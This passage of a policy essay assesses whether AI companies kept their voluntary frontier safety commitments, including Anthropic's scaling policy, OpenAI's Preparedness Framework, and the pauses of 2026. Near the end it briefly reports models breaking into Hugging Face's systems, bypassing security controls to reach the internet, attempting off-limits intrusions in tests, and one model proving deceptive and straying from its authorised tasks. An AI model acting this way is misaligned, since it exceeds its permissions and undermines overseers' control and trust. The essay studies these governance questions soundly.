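Voluntary action can also lead to stricter law. Thomas Lyon, one of the model's three authors, gives an example in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). In 1988 the chemical company DuPont promised to stop making ozone-damaging CFCs by 1999. Two years later governments amended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on such chemicals, to end CFC production by 2000. DuPont had shown that substitutes were feasible, and because it led the market for substitutes, the ban hurt its rivals more. Lyon distinguishes an industry that acts together to avoid regulation from a single company that hopes to profit from it. On this reasoning, a joint pledge by AI companies is more likely to forestall a law than one company's pledge, and a company with unusually good safeguards may want a law that makes its competitors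 match them.

Lyon also warns against assuming that every voluntary programme displaced a law. American governments tend to sponsor such programmes when they cannot get anything stronger. The Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in 1993, abandoned it within months and turned to subsidies and voluntary schemes. Those schemes resulted from political weakness, though Lyon thinks the prospect of a voluntary programme also encourages companies to fight the original proposal. The fourth prediction therefore needs evidence, beyond the existence of pledges and the absence of a law, that legislators who could have acted held back because of the pledges, or that companies used the pledges to argue against a bill. Pledges may also only delay a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents another theoretical model, in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs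 but slows regulation. This fits the fifth prediction better than the idea that pledges block laws permanently.

### Reasons to expect a different result

The ethics principles may be a poor guide to the frontier commitments, for four reasons.

First, there are few frontier developers. All sorts of bodies issued ethics principles, and private companies issued fewer than a quarter of the documents that Jobin and colleagues collected. Only seven companies made the first White House commitments, and 16 signed at Seoul. Economists have long argued that small groups cooperate more easily, because each member can watch the others and one or two may care enough to bear most of the burden. A small group can also agree more easily on a joint offer that forestalls a law. INPO also had few members, but they were nuclear operators that hardly competed with one another. AI developers compete intensely,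 which weakens the argument. Wildeford describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off being careful but each gains by cutting corners. RAND, in a study of seven American security regimes, likewise wrote that competitive pressure raises doubts about relying on AI companies' voluntary security commitments.

The frontier commitments are also easier to test. Many are if-then commitments, in which a company promises a specific action, such as adding safeguards or pausing, if a model reaches a capability threshold. The threshold describes a level of dangerous ability. The ethics principles and the Responsible Care codes had almost nothing of this kind. If the thresholds are clear, the first prediction could fail outright. But a company that writes the threshold, designs the test and reports the result is still assessing itself, as the chemical companies did.

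Motive is a stronger ground for optimism. King and Lenox observe that chemical companies were protecting their reputation, whereas fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they live on. A trade association can repair a reputation without reducing pollution, but publicity cannot restore a fish stock. Several leaders of frontier companies say they fear that AI could kill enormous numbers of people, themselves included. If they mean it, they are in the fishermen's position and have a reason to keep their promises even when nobody is checking. Few of those who issued ethics principles expected a biased hiring program to harm them personally. But a leader who fears catastrophe may also conclude that the worst outcome is for a less careful rival to build such AI first, which would be a reason to drop a promise that slows the company down.

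Finally, the worst harms may allow no second attempt. Wildeford recalls that a dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people in Pennsylvania and led to the state's first law on dam safety. He adds that if the collapse had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to pass a law. People who take this possibility seriously have a much stronger reason to act early than any legislator had in 2019, so laws might come before the incidents expected under the fifth prediction. But AI developers couldn't learn from such a disaster, as other industries have learned from theirs. Three Mile Island frightened nuclear operators into reform without any immediate deaths, and AI developers may or may not get a warning of that kind. Self-regulation has often become effective only after a first disaster, and a scheme that follows this pattern would be of little use against a harm that nobody survives.

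All five predictions come mainly from one earlier round of promises, which is a very small sample. The other industries add only a little evidence, because researchers chose prominent cases and because voluntary codes tend to appear where trust has already failed. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes in industries that the public considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in both rounds. This makes the comparison more relevant, since the same companies may repeat their behaviour, but it means that the second round is not an independent test of the first. The rounds also overlap in time. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in 2023, and Google dropped its exclusions in 2025, when companies were already racing to release the models that the frontier commitments cover. If that race explains both events,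 they are evidence about the second round as much as the first.

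## The frontier safety commitments of 2023 and 2024

The first frontier commitments were mostly promises to test models and report the results. Ten months later, 16 companies promised that in some circumstances they would not build or release a model. It is much easier for outsiders to see whether a company has released a model than whether it has taken enough care, so the later promises should be easier to check.

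### From the White House to Seoul

In the text that the White House published in July 2023, seven companies said that they would:

1. have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, through a forum that they would set up or join;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run it;
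4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on every significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations and safety tests;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. build frontier systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last two commitments could have come from almost any set of ethics principles. Others describe things an outsider can look for, such as a reward scheme or a published report. But the commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If that frontier moves as models improve, a company slightly behind the leader has not promised to test or report on its newest model.

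More importantly, Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect their decisions to release a model, or how they would decide whether to let anyone download its weights. A company could therefore discover that a model helped people make weapons and release it anyway without breaking its commitments. Within five days, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had acted on the companies' promise of a forum by launching the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not founding members.

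In September the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

Meanwhile, three developers had written more detailed policies. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, drawing on a design by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. The policy covered catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program would be at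 ASL-1, and Anthropic placed its own best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. It defined ASL-3 in advance and promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI would rate each model's risk, with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. It could release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. A new Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a deputy would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. The chief executive could also decide without consulting the group.

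Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024 and described it as a pilot. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explained that future models might bring risks beyond those of existing ones. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, counted seven "critical capability levels" in the six-page document. A model would reach the first level for autonomy if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

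The Seoul commitments came four days later and extended this approach to companies that had no such policy. Each signatory had until the next AI summit, in France in early 2025, to publish its safety framework. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them and give examples. It would also describe the company's safeguards, what the company would do if a model reached a threshold, and what part outsiders played in assessing the risks. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below these thresholds.

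In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, welcomed the companies' agreement to set out "red lines". The EU expert group had deleted that term from its guidelines five years earlier. But each company at Seoul would set its own red lines rather than agree on shared ones, with advice from its government "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in AGORA's copy of the text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed the commitments, but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

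### An if-then commitment, step by step

The Seoul text left the details to each company. Anthropic had already worked out its own in 2023, and its rule on models that can copy themselves shows how an if-then commitment works.

The first element is a capability threshold. Under the 2023 policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse much more likely or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at 50 per cent of a listed set of tasks. The threshold applied even if the model needed some further training to succeed, as long as this cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Anthropic counted such abilities, even if the model normally refused to use them, because a thief could cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

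Anthropic then had to test for that ability every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, even during training. Effective compute is roughly the computation the model would have required without any improvements in training methods. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from real danger. If a model narrowly avoided the warning, its effective compute would grow at most fourfold before the next test. It should therefore still be short of the dangerous level, provided Anthropic had estimated the sixfold margin correctly.

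If the model triggered the warning, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security before it could continue training. That meant criminals and other attackers without a state's resources would be unlikely to steal the weights, and even a state could not steal them without significant expense. Before Anthropic could release the model, world-class experts also had to try and fail to get the model's help with a catastrophic attack, after spending at least many dozens of hours on each area of risk.

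If the security was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. What happened next depended on the findings:

- If the warning had come too early and the model was not close to ASL-3, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stop until the security was in place.
- If the model had already passed ASL-3, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

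Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy was less clear about who would decide. The chief executive and the head of information security would take part in any decision to delete a model. A Responsible Scaling Officer would make sure the company carried out the policy, and the board would approve any changes to it after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic did not say who would judge whether a warning had come too early, although training might restart because of that judgement. The need for board approval provided some protection, since the company could not resume training after a false alarm without amending the policy. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe.

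### Google's 2018 promise on bias compared

The table compares Anthropic's rule on self-replication with Google's promise to "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people".

| | Google, 2018 | Anthropic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The company, with nobody named to judge compliance | The company, with an officer responsible for implementation and a board that approves changes |
| Trigger | None | 50 per cent success on listed tasks |
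| Action | "Seek to avoid" unjust impacts | Put stated security in place, or pause training |
| Evidence | None specified | Test results for the board and the trust, and for the public "where possible" |
| Consequence of breach | None stated | A report to the board and the trust, but no penalty |

Anthropic's rule is much more specific than Google's promise on bias, except about the consequence of a breach. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the rule, although legislators have since attached penalties to some promises of this kind. The comparison slightly favors Anthropic, because the promise on bias was among Google's vaguer ones. Google's exclusion of weapons was more definite and applied without a trigger.

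Anthropic's own policy contained vaguer promises too. A model would also reach ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic did not say how large an increase was substantial. It admitted that tests for this were "fundamentally difficult" and that people still disagreed about how such an attack might happen. Two competent experts could read the same test results and reach different conclusions. The 50 per cent rule was clearer, but it depended on a list of tasks, and within about a year Anthropic was using different tasks.

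OpenAI's thresholds were similarly uneven. In cybersecurity, a model was high-risk if it could find valuable weaknesses in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them without human help. A specialist could probably recognise that ability. For biological and similar weapons, one test of high risk was whether the model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training in a relevant field. OpenAI's sample scorecard for reporting results had "X%" in place of most of the numbers. OpenAI could also lower a model's rating by restricting access to trusted users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought the document better than expected but "very vague" in several places, and wrote that it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit.

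Companies could have used numbers more widely. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested basing the thresholds on estimates of yearly risk, with the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower than the ASL-4 threshold. Such thresholds would be more exact as written, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, so a company would have a lot of freedom in making its estimate.

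### Twelve safety frameworks graded

After Seoul there were enough safety frameworks for a systematic comparison. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

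Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent and Google DeepMind at 20 per cent. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest | With every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% | 39% |
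| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

A company could thus score three times the median by copying promises its competitors had already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow risk officers, audits and board committees from older industries. Scores for analysing risks are low even with every peer's best practice, and Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

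These figures measure more than vagueness. A framework loses marks for having no risk officer or internal audit, however clearly the company has written the rest. The scores on individual criteria say more about the first prediction:

- Eight of the 12 frameworks scored 10 per cent or less for numerical capability thresholds. Companies often wrote of "meaningful uplift" without defining it.
- No framework scored above 10 per cent for numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get round them.
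- No framework scored above 50 per cent for a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances.
- Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

Companies were therefore fairly open about how they would make decisions but committed to much less about the outcomes. OpenAI's leaders had the final say, including on whether to accept the risk that remained after safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say.

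Several companies also measured their models' risks against those of competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. It would therefore apply if Meta built the first model able to carry out a certain cyberattack, but might not if a competitor had already released an equally capable model, even though attackers would then have two such models to choose from. Google DeepMind similarly compared its models with those widely available.

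One argument for this approach is that withholding a model may protect few people if attackers can already use a competitor's. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out using other companies' language models as a baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom". By May 2025 its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, although it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Such comparisons also make a breach harder to prove, because outsiders would need to know the capabilities of competitors' models too.

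Stelling and colleagues caution that they graded documents and did not examine conduct. A company with good practices but a brief framework would therefore score badly, while one that published strong promises and ignored them would score well. They also checked only whether a company had promised something, not whether the promise was good, so a threshold far too high to prevent harm could still earn marks. The grading involved judgement, and another group rated Meta well below Google DeepMind, whereas Stelling and colleagues rated it slightly above. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

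The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. A score of 18 per cent therefore shows that the frontier commitments fell far short of practice in those industries, but not whether they improved on the ethics principles. Nobody graded the principles of 2018 and 2019 on the same scale, but most would probably have scored close to zero, because they contained no thresholds, tests or rules for stopping. The study also covers the versions in force in 2025, some of which differ considerably from the first texts. OpenAI's original framework, for instance, included a process for finding unknown types of risk, on which almost every company later scored zero.

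The first prediction, that the texts would be too vague to breach, holds for most of the new promises. The precise ones mainly concern testing and publication, such as the deadline for publishing a framework or the intervals between Anthropic's tests. These can be breached, and in 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The prediction is largely right about the more important promises to pause or withhold a model, because the company usually sets the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's original rule on self-replication is the clearest exception.

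## Whether companies kept their frontier commitments, 2023–2026

The fullest check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored all 16 signatories on them. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

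The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those figures imply that the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had public evidence for about half of the indicators on that commitment, on average.

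A score of zero does not prove a breach, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company could keep the other seven without disclosing it. A company might even have a good reason not to disclose its practices, since a detailed account of how it protects its model weights could help a thief. Some signatories largely do not develop models and have few weights to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

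A point also proves little about conduct, because it shows that a company described a practice, which may have worked badly or begun before the company promised anything. Some indicators were also easy to satisfy, such as whether a company "advances AI safety research". Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, partly to show whether they changed anything. Without such reports, the scores mainly measure disclosure. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, the public could confirm only about half of what the average signatory had promised.

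### Late frameworks and missing system cards

Promises to publish are easier to check, because an outsider can see whether the document exists. The 16 original signatories at Seoul had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, and not all of them did. In March 2026, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted Anthropic and 11 other companies with similar frameworks. Even if all 12 were among the 16, four signatories still had no such framework a year after the deadline. xAI published a draft in time for the summit and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

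System cards caused more argument. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. That August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was keeping them. The Seoul text set no deadline for reports on individual models, which helps Google's case, but a safety report is most useful before the public starts using the model.

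In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card at all, on the ground that it was not a frontier model. This may well have been right under the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. In both cases, the company defended itself by interpreting a word: "release" for Google and "frontier" for OpenAI. Neither had to withdraw a promise. The delays also saved only a little time and effort, so they are weak evidence about what companies do when a promise becomes really expensive. (A graver allegation, that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards, now falls under California law.)

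### OpenAI's clause about rivals, April 2025

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, added a section on what would happen if another developer released a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements in that area, under these conditions:

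- it had rigorously confirmed that the rival had done this;
- the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledged the change;
- its safeguards remained more protective than the rival's, and it shared information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the strict-looking conditions, and the one about overall risk may be easy to meet once criminals can use a rival's unprotected model. Anthropic had a similar clause by then. Both clauses made promises that had looked unconditional depend on what competitors did.

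OpenAI also narrowed the framework by removing persuasion from the risks it tracked. It argued that the dangers of persuasive AI did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It added that many of these dangers needed solutions from society at large.

The new version was still strict about the most dangerous models. If a model reached the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the standard was missing and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI had to apply the halt rule 16 months later.

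### Anthropic withdraws its pause rule, February 2026

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, two years and five months after the first version. Earlier versions had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", which many readers understood to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 omits this statement. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, describe several related changes.

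| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such statement |
| Safeguards for future models | Specified for two levels beyond current capabilities | Specified for the next level only |
| Security against thieves backed by a state | Anthropic's own requirement at a higher level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
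| AI that speeds up AI research | At the lower of two thresholds, a case showing that Anthropic had made the risks acceptable | A single, higher threshold, at which Anthropic pursues the relevant goals in its roadmap |
| Effect of competitors | Start with strong safeguards and weaken them if rivals lack similar ones | Start with weaker safeguards and strengthen them if rivals do so, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

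Anthropic still made some promises that did not depend on its rivals. It would keep its ASL-3 protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), limits on access, and security for the model weights. If a model became able to sabotage the training or use of later models, Anthropic would describe that ability and how it monitored the model. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that had more effective safeguards at a comparable cost.

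Anthropic replaced the pause rule with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for the coming months and years. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic will grade its progress publicly, but it says these are goals rather than "hard commitments".

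Anthropic publishes the other document, a Risk Report, every three to six months. It describes what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place, then gives Anthropic's assessment of the overall risk and its reasons for going ahead. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they add significantly to the risk from its public ones. If Anthropic went ahead partly because a model added little to existing risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

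Outside experts have a smaller part. They must review a Risk Report only if it concerns a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the report significantly, according to Williams and Freund. A model is "highly capable" if it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. No Anthropic model required such a review in February 2026, although the company was already running trials. A third party also checks every year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

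Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests had not clearly shown when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the US federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

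The policy also argues that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less responsible developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that when reaching a threshold means a costly pause, a company has a motive to decide that its model has not reached it. This is a serious weakness in any if-then commitment that lets the company do the measuring, but Anthropic could have addressed it without dropping the pause, by letting someone else decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

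Some critics felt that Anthropic had broken a promise, or had at least let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund partly agree. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, but Anthropic gave the impression that the pause rule was binding and did not correct it. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

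Williams and Freund's overall view was more positive than their first reaction. Anthropic could have kept the rule and paused, kept it and then used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and believed it was better to be honest about that. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use.

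This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but it supports the second prediction. Two commentators who knew the policy well had expected Anthropic not to pause when the time came. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", where the requirements would be very hard to meet alone. It had kept the easier part of the promise by introducing ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and it reported that their cost was reasonable. The policy deserves some credit for those safeguards, because Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to comply.

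One of the altered requirements would soon have applied to Anthropic. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had announced that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, even at the lower of its two research thresholds. Under the new policy, it was expected to pursue its roadmap and could include some of the same analysis in a Risk Report.

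Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on the promise. It changed its policy before the pause rule applied and published its reasons, as the Seoul commitments permit. But at Seoul it also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to judge a model's risk unacceptably high in a published Risk Report and still release the model, which would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

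### OpenAI and Astra, August and September 2026

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work they wanted to do. OpenAI did so first, after an accident during a hacking test. Agents powered by one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work, and estimates that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

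No rule in the Preparedness Framework specifically required this two-week pause. The instruction to halt did not apply because OpenAI had not rated any model as Critical. The company's leaders chose to stop because of what had happened.

The framework did affect how OpenAI handled a different model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on Astra and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet them.

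Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. This is mostly right, because under the framework even a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical needs extra safeguards during development. But at the threshold itself the framework requires a halt, and OpenAI continued the work that met its new controls. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was over the threshold, or that the framework required a halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it was now doing. Both defences are possible, and an outsider cannot easily refute either, because OpenAI decided when the evidence was sufficient and which safeguards were adequate.

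OpenAI gave the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had taken over a computer through a well-defended browser and had gained full control of a hardened operating system, in each case by combining flaws it had found. OpenAI now required safeguards that would "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model in these ways, and that would detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its hacking restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, imitating the conditions of the Hugging Face accident, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

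OpenAI concluded that these safeguards were sufficient for release, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. It did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. It had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. On OpenAI's reading of its own rule, therefore, it never had to halt everything.

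OpenAI also did not update the framework before it faced a Critical model, though it had said it expected to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a revision was under way. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by then the company was also disputing a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team in July.

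Even so, the Astra episode is the best evidence so far against the second prediction. OpenAI announced that a commercially important model had reached the company's highest danger level, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and held back a large training run for longer than the initial two weeks. It could have kept calling its test results inconclusive, as the argument about incentives would suggest. A published threshold gave the company's safety staff a definite standard to cite. However, the delay lasted weeks, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have accepted a six-month delay.

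OpenAI paused twice more in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security controls and accessed the internet without authorisation. Like the Hugging Face pause, this delay was a response to an incident.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

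Here the company sacrificed a planned product launch, but it is less clear that it did so because of a published promise. OpenAI had written in August that it now demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, and on 1 September that models like Astra needed a "very high standard" of alignment, but neither statement defined a threshold. On the day of the Reuters story, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to put such practices into writing, so outsiders could see that it had applied a standard but could not check it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

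### Anthropic's restricted models and delayed training

Anthropic has limited access to its most capable models by selling them in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its 9 November products, Fable and Mythos, share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research and apply for it.

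Version 3.0 of the scaling policy requires only half of this arrangement, the classifiers and limits on access for models that could help with biological weapons. As Williams and Freund noticed, it no longer mentions cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as a capability under assessment. Anthropic's restrictions on hacking therefore went beyond the policy's requirements. The commercial sacrifice is also limited, because Anthropic can sell Fable to everyone else and loses business mainly from customers who want the blocked abilities and do not qualify for Mythos.

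Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January. Anthropic would use the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

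According to Constantin, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved, which had delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei called this wait an experiment, and he wants Congress to impose a longer one on the whole industry. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) gives the length as perhaps 60 to 90 days.

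Anthropic's leaders chose the training delay. Amodei described the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral", and nine months earlier Anthropic had removed the language that might have required a pause. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic expected to adopt stronger safeguards if it had a clear lead, but Amodei put its lead at a few months at most, which is hardly clear. The case therefore shows that a company may slow down without a rule, but not that a rule would have made it do so.

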